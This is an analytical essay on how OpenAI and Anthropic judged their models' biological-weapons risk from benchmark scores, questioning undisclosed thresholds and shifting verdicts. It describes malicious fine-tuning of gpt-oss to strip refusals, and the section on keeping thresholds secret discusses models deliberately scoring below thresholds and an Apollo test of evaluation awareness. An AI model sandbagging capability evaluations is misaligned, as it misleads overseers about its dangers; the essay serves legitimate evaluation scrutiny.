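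On Cloning Scenarios, o1-preview did fall clearly short of human experts. The near-final version scored 39.4%, about halfway between guessing (20%) and the experts (60%). But this test may well be harder than helping a novice. FutureHouse wrote it to see whether models can assist professional biologists with new research, and experts need specialized software and 10 to 60 minutes for each question. Some biological threats require only simpler cloning, or none. The measurement also looks odd, because the test has only 41 questions and four of the five results OpenAI reported were exactly 39.4%.

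Righetti also doubted that a model's performance alone is a good guide to how a novice would perform with its help. On an earlier set of long-form biology questions, OpenAI had found that novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, although GPT-4o alone later scored close to zero. He acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the grading in between. There was also some evidence on the other side. When the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models DNA software, their cloning scores did not clearly change.

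OpenAI's o1-preview matched experts on the test where failure would have been reassuring. It clearly failed only one test, which a dangerous model might also fail. Righetti concluded that he could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and he did not know whether OpenAI could. He did not claim that the model was dangerous, and he credited OpenAI with publishing enough detail for an outsider to check. OpenAI seems to have based its favorable verdict mainly on the belief that a model can't replace laboratory skill. That belief may have been correct, but none of the three tests examined it.

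### Deep research, February 2025

Deep research was a version of OpenAI's forthcoming o3 model that searched the web in many steps and wrote reports. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) again gave a medium rating but warned that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". OpenAI expected its models to cross the high threshold soon and was investing more in safeguards and harder tests.

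This was more informative than another "medium" would have been, because OpenAI was admitting that the scores had raised its estimate of the risk and was making a prediction. But readers could not tell how close the model was to the threshold. OpenAI explained that its staff used "indicators", which map test results to risk levels, and that the Safety Advisory Group looked more closely whenever a result reached or came near an indicator threshold. The company did not publish the indicator values, and it presented the biology scores only in charts. "On the cusp" could mean that every score was a little below its indicator, or that some scores were above and the group had found reasons to discount them.

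By this time OpenAI had also made ProtocolQA harder by turning 108 of the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, so that a model had to propose the fix instead of picking it from a list. This was a sensible response to a test that models had begun to pass, but it also changed what the scores could show. OpenAI's models now scored below experts, even though one had matched them on the old version.

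OpenAI wrote at length about a new problem with the scores, which it calls contamination. A model that browses the web can find a test's answers online and score well without having the skill. The company planned to block websites that contained answers, measure how much browsing affected the results, and write new tests that it would never publish. Discounting a score for contamination is fair when the model has found an answer key, because a novice whose experiment fails will have no answer key to find online. Discounting is harder to justify when the model has found the correct protocol or a useful discussion among scientists, since it could find the same material for a novice.

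### o3 and the choice of baseline, April 2025

OpenAI first used the second version of its framework when it released o3 and the smaller o4-mini in April 2025. The Safety Advisory Group determined that neither model reached High in any category, and OpenAI repeated its "on the cusp" warning almost word for word. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) bases its biology verdict on four automated tests, down from six for deep research. Ho and Berg (2025), who reviewed eight companies' testing in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, remarked that the card's biology section was substantially shorter than those for OpenAI's previous models.

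This time OpenAI published expert baselines. For the open-ended ProtocolQA, it had recruited 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus score, presumably from pooling their answers, was 54%. Every version of o3 and o4-mini scored below the consensus, and all but one scored below the median. The exception, a version of o3 that could browse the web and that OpenAI had trained not to refuse dangerous questions, scored 43%.

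On the tacit-knowledge test, every model OpenAI plotted except o3-mini beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%, but none beat the consensus baseline of 80%. On 350 virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, every model, including GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%. On long-form questions about the stages of making a weapon, the versions without refusals scored above 20% at every stage. OpenAI said this test was close to saturation but did not explain what 20% signified.

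OpenAI did not say which of these baselines o3 had to reach to be rated High. If the standard was a typical expert, o3 met it on the virology test and, in one configuration, on ProtocolQA, and exceeded it on tacit knowledge, where it beat four out of five experts. If the standard was the experts' consensus, o3 fell short on both tests for which OpenAI gave a consensus baseline. The favorable verdict is therefore consistent with a consensus standard, but also with the Safety Advisory Group having no standard and judging the scores insufficient after seeing them.

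The argument for the median is that a novice who wants help with a failed experiment doesn't need an adviser better than a panel of scientists. A typical PhD would already be a great improvement on working alone. The argument for the consensus is that answering written questions is easier than guiding someone through laboratory work, so a developer might demand a very high score on the written test to make up for the difference. The definition of High doesn't settle the choice, because it describes what novices can do and doesn't mention experts' scores, which leaves the kind of free number that Worrall warned about.

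If the questions and scoring of the tacit-knowledge test stayed the same, beating the expert at the 80th percentile cannot have been OpenAI's standard for High. GPT-4o had already done so with its score of 66.7% in September 2024, and OpenAI had rated it low. The same comparison suggests an answer to a question Righetti had to leave open: o1-preview, which scored 69.1%, probably did better than most experts.

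A developer could reasonably call o3's 43% on ProtocolQA a tie with the median PhD's 42%. The test has 108 questions, so one percentage point is about one question, and the margin of error from the choice of questions alone is roughly nine points either way. OpenAI also warned that online discussions of the original test might have contaminated the results. A tie with the median PhD is still a high score, and whether it is worrying depends on a standard that OpenAI did not give.

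The four tests also differ in relevance. Ho and Berg thought SecureBio's virology test was much more informative than ProtocolQA because it was meant to test practical knowledge useful for work with animal viruses. The errors in ProtocolQA are artificial, and a person following a published protocol could look up the correct version. o3 did best on the virology test. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a later review of OpenAI's testing, noted that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and that OpenAI had never explained why it thought this fell short of meaningful help. Ho and Berg took a poor score on such tests as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but they considered a high score highly ambiguous evidence of real-world help. Even so, they thought that beating experts on the virology test gave the worry special credibility.

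### The precautionary verdict on ChatGPT agent, July 2025

ChatGPT agent combined deep research with a remote web browser and a terminal for running code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) contains the company's first precautionary verdict in biology. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it would treat the model as High anyway and apply the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI had previously argued that its models were safe enough to release because they lacked the dangerous capability. AI Lab Watch pointed out that this was the first time OpenAI had argued that a model was safe because of its safeguards.

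The scores on OpenAI's own tests barely reflect the change. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on the virology questions, and it again scored between 63% and 80% on tacit knowledge. It had the highest score on the open-ended ProtocolQA, but only because OpenAI had lowered o3's score from 43% after further work to remove contamination. After that correction, no model in the comparison reached the experts' median of 42%, and ChatGPT agent was also below their consensus score.

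| Report | Test | Model's score | Expert baseline | Biology verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 74.5% near-final, 81% final | about 79%, with Google | Medium |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Tacit knowledge | 69.1% near-final | none published | Medium |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% near-final | 60% | Medium |
| Deep research, February 2025 | Six biology tests | shown in charts only | none given in the text | Medium, "on the cusp" of high |
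| o3, April 2025 | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 43% at best, later revised down | median 42%, consensus 54% | Not High |
| o3, April 2025 | Tacit knowledge | between 63% and 80% | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Not High |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | ProtocolQA, open-ended | below 42% | median 42%, consensus 54% | High, as a precaution |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Tacit knowledge | between 63% and 80% | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | High, as a precaution |

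OpenAI deserves some credit for revising o3's score. In April it warned that contamination might have inflated the ProtocolQA results. If that was true, a cleaner test should have produced a lower score, and in July it did. The contamination claim therefore passes Lakatos's test. But OpenAI didn't publish this check until three months after it released o3, and it never said that its April verdict depended on discounting the 43%.

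OpenAI explained the new verdict by saying that ChatGPT agent was an incremental improvement on models that had almost reached the threshold. It added that recent gains might each look minor but could together move a model across the threshold.

OpenAI also had outside evidence, which had played no visible part in its April verdict on biology. Eight members of SecureBio tested a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests. They found it better than o3 on tasks that benefit from searching and comparing many sources, and about as good on tasks that gain little from this. They thought the agent's ability to search and compare sources gave it some new capabilities that a malicious user would find particularly useful.

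SecureBio's findings rest on small numbers. On the hard questions its testers picked from their virology test, ChatGPT agent failed just as o3 had. The agent's clearest lead came on ten World-Class Biology questions, which SecureBio chose because they depended on a thorough literature search and o3 usually got them wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, and o3 averaged 1.5. A model no better than o3 would get four or more right about one time in twenty, so the lead is suggestive. On two further tests the agent did worse than o3. SecureBio attributed this to a product change during testing, when the agent began to answer after a single short step of reasoning instead of a long search. SecureBio was explaining away a low score, much as a developer might explain away a high one. It or OpenAI could have checked the explanation by repeating the tests once the product worked normally.

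OpenAI also had seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity spend three to five hours each with the model. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They saw substantial potential for it to help users, especially graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields who already had laboratory experience. But they thought inexperienced users would still need practical skill and judgment, and the model made mistakes that could set back even semi-experienced people by months. Since OpenAI defines High by how much the model helps a novice, these findings come close to the threshold without clearly reaching it.

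### Did the scores move the verdict?

OpenAI's argument about small gains is sound but limited. A developer that clears each new model because it is only slightly better than the last one it cleared could keep doing so until its models were far above the threshold. Weak pieces of evidence can also add up to strong evidence. If three independent results are each 1.5 times as likely from a model above the threshold as from one below it, their combined likelihood ratio is about 3.4. That should raise a reader's probability that the model is above the threshold from 20% to 46%.

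However, OpenAI's own tests showed almost no such gain between April and July. Compared with the experts, ChatGPT agent did no better on any of the four tests than o3 had seemed to do in April, and it did slightly worse on ProtocolQA. The tests are also not independent, because three of them ask written questions about laboratory troubleshooting or tacit knowledge, and a model that is good at one will tend to be good at the others. If evidence changed the verdict, most of it came from SecureBio and the invited experts, who could see what browsing added. This is a reasonable account of July, and it means OpenAI responded to evidence even though its standard test results had barely changed.

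A verdict from the following month is harder to explain in this way, because OpenAI's stated reason had more to do with future models than with the one it had tested. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), OpenAI also treated gpt-5-thinking as High, though it again had no definitive evidence and described the model as still on the cusp. It wrote that it was doing this "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable.

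SecureBio had compared gpt-5-thinking with o3. On the virology test, gpt-5-thinking scored 41.4% and o3 scored 42.0%, while human experts scored 22.6%. o3 led on the human pathogen test, by 58.3% to 53.7%, and the two were nearly level on the general molecular biology test, at 49.2% and 48.0%. gpt-5-thinking led only on World-Class Biology, by 47.6% to 44.1%. SecureBio also tested versions of the two models without refusals manually and found them broadly similar. On OpenAI's own tacit-knowledge test, o3 still had the highest score of any model.

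OpenAI declared o3 to be below High in April, and four months later it treated gpt-5-thinking, a model of about the same ability, as High. The two verdicts do not strictly contradict each other, because the second was a precaution, and OpenAI did not claim that gpt-5-thinking had the capability. But if OpenAI could not rule out High for gpt-5-thinking, similar scores cannot have been enough to rule it out for o3. AI Lab Watch had already concluded in July that OpenAI had not ruled out dangerous capabilities in its past models.

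The simplest explanation is that the burden of proof changed. In April OpenAI seems to have asked whether the evidence showed that o3 was High, and by July whether it showed that ChatGPT agent was not. OpenAI may have changed its approach because it had been investing in safeguards since at least February, and a High verdict requires less new work once the safeguards exist. It could also have been influenced by Anthropic, which had recently activated stronger protections for a new model as a precaution because it could not clearly rule out the risk. OpenAI mentions neither as a reason, so this is conjecture, but either would explain a new verdict on nearly unchanged scores.

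OpenAI was probably right to move the burden of proof. Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic's step was largely justified because the existing tests could not rule this out. The same reasoning supports OpenAI's decision. However, because the burden of proof moved, the change of verdict between April and August 2025 could mislead readers into thinking that OpenAI's models had become much more dangerous. The models' scores rose modestly on tasks that depend on searching and otherwise changed little.

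The scores probably mattered most earlier. Because of them, OpenAI had concluded by February that its models were close to the threshold, and without them it would have had no reason for precaution in July. They influenced the decision to prepare for High, but they do not explain when the verdict changed.

### The verdict in 2026

Models have since scored well above most experts on written tests. In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The later version scored 52.0% on the virology test, making it the first OpenAI model to outscore every expert who had taken it. It also beat the experts on SecureBio's three other question-and-answer tests, except for one person who had answered only two questions on one of them. The results on practical computer tasks were less conclusive because the model often refused, which left few attempts to score on some tasks, and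 some of its refusals contained partial solutions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives the company's current position. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, again as a precaution, and this time it gives numerical indicative thresholds, which its framework leaves out. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests for High. OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may be saturated and is considering retiring them.

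Astra scored 55.78% on the virology test, above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 31%, which is its estimate of how an expert at the 80th percentile would score. On the open-ended ProtocolQA, Astra scored 41.36%, below the threshold of 54%. Because Astra refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculates an upper bound by counting refusals as correct answers. This raises the scores to 63.11% and 45.37%, so Astra is still above the virology threshold and below the ProtocolQA one.

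The ProtocolQA threshold is the same 54% that OpenAI called the experts' consensus in 2025. OpenAI now calls it the 80th-percentile expert's score, apparently for the same 19 scientists, and doesn't explain the change. The two measures are different, although they could coincide. The new description matches those used for the virology test and for TroubleshootingBench, a newer set of questions based on unpublished protocols. OpenAI named the 80th-percentile score on TroubleshootingBench, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold in August 2025, a year before Astra's release, so in its timing that threshold comes close to an advance criterion.

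When OpenAI declared o3 to be below High, the model's scores exceeded OpenAI's 2026 thresholds on at least two of four tests. In SecureBio's run of the virology test, o3 scored 42.0%, well above the 31% threshold. On tacit knowledge it beat 63%, which is the 80th-percentile score and so presumably the threshold. It missed the threshold on ProtocolQA. On TroubleshootingBench it came within a percentage point of gpt-5-thinking, the highest-scoring model in the comparison. The April verdict therefore depended on a choice of baseline that OpenAI had not disclosed and has since changed. The verdict may still have been correct, since OpenAI still doesn't claim to know that any of these models can help a novice.

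ProtocolQA is now the only one of the four tests on which OpenAI's model scores below the threshold, and the score is hard to interpret. Astra scored 41.36%, lower than the 43% OpenAI first reported for o3 seventeen months earlier, although OpenAI calls Astra the most capable model it has ever broadly deployed. Contamination may explain part of the difference, since OpenAI later lowered o3's figure, and Astra's refusals may explain more of it. But if much better models hardly improve on a test, its questions or grading may be limiting scores. A dangerous model could then fail the test too, and Astra's failure would not meet Righetti's condition for a reassuring one.

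OpenAI followed the three tests that indicated Astra was High, and did not use the ProtocolQA result to argue that it was below High. It added that further laboratory studies with novices "may ultimately change this conclusion", but did not say what result would change it.

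## OpenAI's gpt-oss and thresholds that were not disclosed

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and train it further, so an attacker could train gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests. OpenAI can monitor users and strengthen protections when it serves a model online, but it could not add safeguards to downloaded copies of gpt-oss or take them back.

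Testing only the released version would therefore have missed much of the risk. OpenAI's framework suggests fine-tuning a model during testing if the company plans to release its weights. So OpenAI trained dangerous, unreleased versions of gpt-oss-120b and tested whether they reached the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity.

### Making the model as dangerous as possible

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call their method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general scientific ability.

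For biology, they then trained the model to search the web while answering questions from several biology datasets. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player exploits a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text.

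This elicitation was much more thorough than prompting the released model, so a low score afterwards is more reassuring. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may still not have reached the model's limits, because their training sets were small and their tools basic. An attacker might also restore some of the biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. However, OpenAI's o4-mini was trained on about twice as much biology data and scored about the same on biology tests, which is some evidence that restoring this knowledge would not easily improve the model.

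The cybersecurity result was fairly clear. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. In five simulated networks, where a model has to chain several steps into a complete attack, no model succeeded without help. According to Wallace and colleagues, success on these tests would not have established High capability, but failure in the simulated networks could rule it out.

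In biology, the results depended on the test:

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on making a weapon | above the baseline | about 20% |
| Tacit knowledge | between 63% and 80% | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | below 42% | median 42%, 54% for a stronger baseline |
| TroubleshootingBench | below 36.4% | 80th percentile 36.4% |

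OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either category. It also reports that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, at least one existing open model already scored close to gpt-oss.

### A verdict that leaned on o3

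One reason Wallace and colleagues gave for reassurance was that the fine-tuned model was less capable than o3, which OpenAI had declared below High in April. But on SecureBio's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had also never disclosed which baseline o3 would have had to beat to reach High, so any uncertainty about the April verdict applied to the comparison too.

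OpenAI was also no longer consistent about the burden of proof. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent as High in July and gpt-5-thinking as High in August, but it gave gpt-oss a favorable verdict without taking that precaution. The fine-tuned model's weaker scores on some of OpenAI's own tests may justify the difference. But a High verdict would also probably have blocked the release of gpt-oss, because a downloaded model cannot keep the kind of extra safeguards that OpenAI added to ChatGPT agent. OpenAI does not mention this as a consideration.

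The comparison with other open models supports a different claim, about how much this release added to existing risk. Wallace and colleagues conclude in the abstract of a later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the "net new harm" is limited. That could be true even if every model in the comparison were High. They recognize that a series of small steps like this one could still reach High.

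### METR's request for clear criteria

OpenAI invited reviews of its method from SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI limited the review to improvements in elicitation and testing that it could make in 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model. It published its account in October (METR, 2025).

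OpenAI counts nine of the 17 requests as adopted, while METR's table shows eight. The difference is probably METR's urgent request for clear criteria for High and a justification of them, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR lists as only partly addressed. METR considered the other five urgent requests implemented. For instance, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance and reran all the models.

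METR had concentrated on ProtocolQA because, by its count, this was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. The decision about High therefore seemed to depend heavily on that test. METR's count uses the weaker, 80th-percentile baseline for tacit knowledge. With the experts' consensus as the baseline instead, o3 would have beaten the baselines on only two tests.

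OpenAI's documents show why METR wanted an explicit standard. In August 2025, OpenAI was already labeling 54% on ProtocolQA in two ways, as the experts' consensus score in the model card and as their 80th-percentile score in the fine-tuning study by Wallace and colleagues. For tacit knowledge, the study gives only the consensus score of 80%, which gpt-oss missed, and omits the 80th-percentile score of 63%, which it beat. Nothing suggests that Wallace and colleagues meant to mislead, and the model card gives both figures, but readers could not tell which one counted as the threshold.

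OpenAI says it clarified the criteria and kept ProtocolQA as a "required component" of the assessment. It rejected a separate recommendation to drop the test from its thresholds, because ProtocolQA gave a signal no other test did. "Required" could mean that a model must pass ProtocolQA to count as High, or only that OpenAI must run the test. Under the first meaning, a low ProtocolQA score would be enough for a favorable verdict, however well the model did on other tests.

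When METR asked for the criteria, OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". This is an odd answer to a question about capability, because safeguards change how risky a release is without changing what the model can do. When METR asked again after the study came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology and chemistry. It did not share the numbers, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

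The two answers are compatible, since a company can set thresholds in advance and still let its judgment override them, but they leave open how often that happens. OpenAI also wrote that the default gpt-oss-120b did not reach its indicative thresholds, and that every model it compared beat the 80th-percentile expert on tacit knowledge. If "every model" includes the default one, either the threshold on that test was higher than the expert's 63%, or a model had to pass several tests before OpenAI counted it as reaching the thresholds, and outsiders can't tell which.

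### What a private criterion can do

An undisclosed threshold can still constrain decisions inside the company. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group wrote down a threshold before seeing the scores, its members would have had to explain to one another why they were dismissing a score above it. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendations, within limits for sensitive information, and can report violations. A private threshold may therefore have led to a better verdict on gpt-oss than judgment alone.

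But an outsider who reads "below High" can't tell from those words whether the company applied a fixed threshold or chose one that suited the scores. In the earlier invented example, a favorable verdict lowers a reader's probability that a model is above the threshold from 20% to 3.4% if the reader knows the developer follows a strict criterion, and not at all if the reader knows it explains away every high score. If the reader thinks the two kinds of developer are equally likely, the verdict lowers the probability only to about 14%, so a developer that did follow a strict criterion gets much less credit than it deserves.

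A developer's statement that it has thresholds is evidence that it has them only if a developer without them would be less likely to say so. OpenAI probably would not invent the claim, since employees could contradict it. But "pre-registered" could mean a dated document that nobody may alter, or a number in a planning file that the team can revise.

The 36.4% threshold for TroubleshootingBench is the one exception to METR's complaint. But OpenAI published it together with gpt-oss's scores, so readers of the model card could not check whether OpenAI had set it before seeing the scores. It could serve as a criterion published in advance only for later models.

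### The case for keeping thresholds secret

The best argument for keeping a threshold secret is that developers or models might game a public one. A developer could stop elicitation just short of the threshold, or train its model to do badly on the relevant questions. A model might learn the threshold from its training data and deliberately score below it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a related experiment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release or cause developers to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, though in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test.

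But keeping the thresholds secret gives little protection against the developer, because the people best placed to manipulate OpenAI's scores work at OpenAI and can know the thresholds. A model could also appear harmless by deliberately answering badly, without knowing the exact threshold. Keeping the test questions secret is much more important, because published questions can end up in training data.

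The risk of spreading hazardous information is a better reason to withhold details of a test than to withhold its cutoff. A question about making a pathogen might help an attacker, but it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing that OpenAI worries when a model scores 54% on a test about faulty protocols, especially as OpenAI already publishes the scores. OpenAI did not consider its thresholds too dangerous to reveal, at least by the time it released Astra.

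There is also a practical argument against publishing thresholds, which METR partly accepts. Evaluators replace and correct tests, as OpenAI did with ProtocolQA, and a public threshold for a faulty version would have to change. Outsiders might then accuse the company of moving the goalposts. Ideally, METR would like developers to publish thresholds and keep them fixed across models. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update thresholds regularly but share them, with the public or with outside reviewers, before any evaluation that uses them. Developers could then correct their tests but not choose the cutoff after seeing the score.

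None of these arguments explains why OpenAI could not tell METR the thresholds. The reviewers had signed nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI had already shown them a detailed description of its data and tasks for malicious fine-tuning, along with transcripts from a fine-tuned o4-mini. A list of cutoffs is far less sensitive than instructions for making a model more dangerous. Lack of time doesn't explain it either, because sharing thresholds that OpenAI had already registered would have taken no work.

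When a developer discloses information only to a reviewer, the public has to rely on what the reviewer is allowed to publish. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its account and made one material change at OpenAI's request. It removed a comparison between the published study and an earlier draft, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR had used the comparison to discuss how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria. METR says its conclusions did not change, but readers cannot learn what the drafts would have shown about the point in dispute.

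OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defends such approval as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. That seems reasonable for trade secrets, but OpenAI could have let METR see the thresholds and publish a sentence confirming that they were set before the scores came in and that gpt-oss had not reached them. A sealed commitment, which later proves that a document existed on a given date, could confirm the timing without a reviewer.

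OpenAI's later guidance only partly fills the gap. In its 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the claim they are testing, the system, the budget, the elicitation and their checks for invalid results, but not the score that would change the conclusion. In its governance framework of the same year, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold", but it does not commit to publishing that document.

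### One outsider's odds

Outsiders can still form a view from the scores without knowing OpenAI's criterion. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, did so in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* (2025; CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). He estimated a roughly 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect fit OpenAI's description of High, and a 35% chance that o3 would.

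Greenblatt thought gpt-oss was nearly as capable as o3 or o4-mini. He was fairly happy with the tests and the reporting, but did not accept that they ruled out High. He gave a 40% chance that OpenAI's filtering of biology data had a big effect. These are rough judgments, and he warned that his understanding of the tests was limited.

His numbers also imply that the comparison with o3 offers little reassurance. Suppose gpt-oss could be High only if the stronger o3 was too. Proof that o3 was High would then raise his estimate for gpt-oss from 25% to about 71% (25 divided by 35).

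A model with a 25% chance of having reached High is probably still below it, and Greenblatt tentatively supported the release. He guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation but save more lives in the longer term, partly because safety researchers could use the model. Readers of OpenAI's verdict learn only that gpt-oss "did not reach High", and cannot tell whether the Safety Advisory Group thought the verdict had a 1% or a 25% chance of being wrong.

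Some people who replied to Greenblatt thought the benchmarks exaggerated the danger. One argued that gpt-oss posed almost no risk because OpenAI had tuned it so heavily to benchmarks and because it made up facts so often. Another, who had worked in a laboratory, pointed out that written tests miss skills such as handling a pipette without contaminating a sample, and was waiting for the results of OpenAI's work with Los Alamos.

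## Anthropic's biology verdicts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4

Anthropic published a system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May. Both give a threshold for most of the biology tests, so readers can compare Anthropic's verdicts with its thresholds, which they could not do with OpenAI's later gpt-oss model card.

Anthropic sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needs ASL-3 safeguards once it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and deploy it. Anthropic measures that help against what people could do with the tools available in 2023. The ASL-4 threshold concerns substantial help to state weapons programs.

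In February, Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 threshold. In May, it also gave Sonnet 4 a favorable verdict, but it released the more capable Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later.

### The thresholds and the scores

Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from "rule-in" tests, which are harder and are meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold. Most of its tests are of the rule-out kind. These are the main ones for ASL-3 in biology:

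| Test | Threshold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial on planning a weapons acquisition | 2.8× or less is acceptable, 5× or more adds significant risk | about 2.1×, later regraded to 1.53× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long-form virology tasks | below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in | 69.7% | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| SecureBio's virology test | February: expert level in every subfield. May: the experts' average of 22.1% | above the human baseline | above 22.1% | above 22.1% |
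| Weapons knowledge questions | as good as experts or better on 27 of 33 | better on 17 | better on 17 | better on 17 |
| LAB-Bench, four tasks | human level on all four | declared saturated | human level on three | "nearing the human baseline" |
| DNA screening test | completes the whole task at least once | not in the February card | not reached | not reached |

Anthropic also had biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte question the models over three days. The specialists wrote a report on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase risk. Anthropic set no numerical threshold for this evaluation.

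Anthropic explains what crossing the threshold would mean only for the uplift trial and the long-form virology tasks. For the other tests, it writes that "the threshold is reached" at a certain score but does not say what it would then conclude. Stein-Perlman complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that readers also mostly cannot tell which tests the verdict depends on.

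The verdicts do not follow simply from the scores. On the long-form virology tasks, Sonnet 4 scored above the 50% rule-out threshold both times, so neither result ruled ASL-3 out. Anthropic commented, correctly, that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold", but a favorable verdict needs a score below the rule-out threshold. In February, Anthropic had described a score in the same range more carefully, writing that the test alone could neither rule ASL-3 out nor rule it in. Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold on one of the two tasks, but Anthropic still wrote that it had not determined whether the model had reached ASL-3.

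The scores on these tasks are also hard to compare over time. Sonnet 4's results are lower than the 69.7% in the February card, yet Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks or the scoring must have changed, although the 50% and 80% thresholds did not.

The threshold on SecureBio's virology test changed. In February, a model had to match experts in every subfield, which would have made it more broadly skilled than any individual expert. By May, it only had to match the experts' average. All three models did, and Anthropic declared the test saturated. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that within a year, Claude went from scoring below world-class virologists to comfortably exceeding them. Retiring the test was reasonable, but Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 even though it had reached the stated threshold.

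The weapons knowledge questions had the opposite problem, a very high threshold, which Stein-Perlman called absurd. A model as good as an expert should match or beat the expert on about half of the questions, or somewhat more if there are many ties, but Anthropic required more than 80%. Anthropic described the model as a stand-in for a novice with help, so that novice would have to outperform people with PhDs in the field on most questions to reach the threshold. All three models beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions, which suggests that they were at about expert level. Anthropic put little trust in the scores because the human graders' marks varied.

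### LAB-Bench after its retirement

LAB-Bench is FutureHouse's public set of biology tests. Anthropic used four of them: ProtocolQA, Cloning Scenarios, a test on DNA sequences and a test on interpreting scientific figures. In February, it reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored slightly higher than its predecessor on all four. It then declared LAB-Bench saturated for the purpose of deciding safety levels and wrote that it would "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation".

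Three months later, Anthropic reported LAB-Bench results for the Claude 4 models against the same threshold, which was human-level performance on all four tests. Opus 4 reached or exceeded human level on three but fell well short on figures, so it was below the threshold. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic did not mention that it had earlier declared the test invalid.

If LAB-Bench could not rule out ASL-3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it could hardly do so for Opus 4, which did better on three of the four parts. The threshold also requires human level on all four parts, so a model can easily miss it for reasons unrelated to the danger. For example, a model that reads figures badly could still give a novice good advice about a protocol. The figure test therefore does not meet Barnett and Thiergart's requirement that passing a rule-out test be necessary for a model to be dangerous.

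The omission probably did not affect either verdict. Anthropic did not clear Opus 4, and it did not mention LAB-Bench when summarizing why it cleared Sonnet 4. It may have just copied the test's description from one card to the next. But a reader who counts the thresholds each model missed would treat the LAB-Bench result as reassuring, when Anthropic had already decided that it was not. In the same card, Anthropic openly retired a programming test that both Claude 4 models had passed, so it could easily have added a similar sentence about LAB-Bench.

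### The uplift trial

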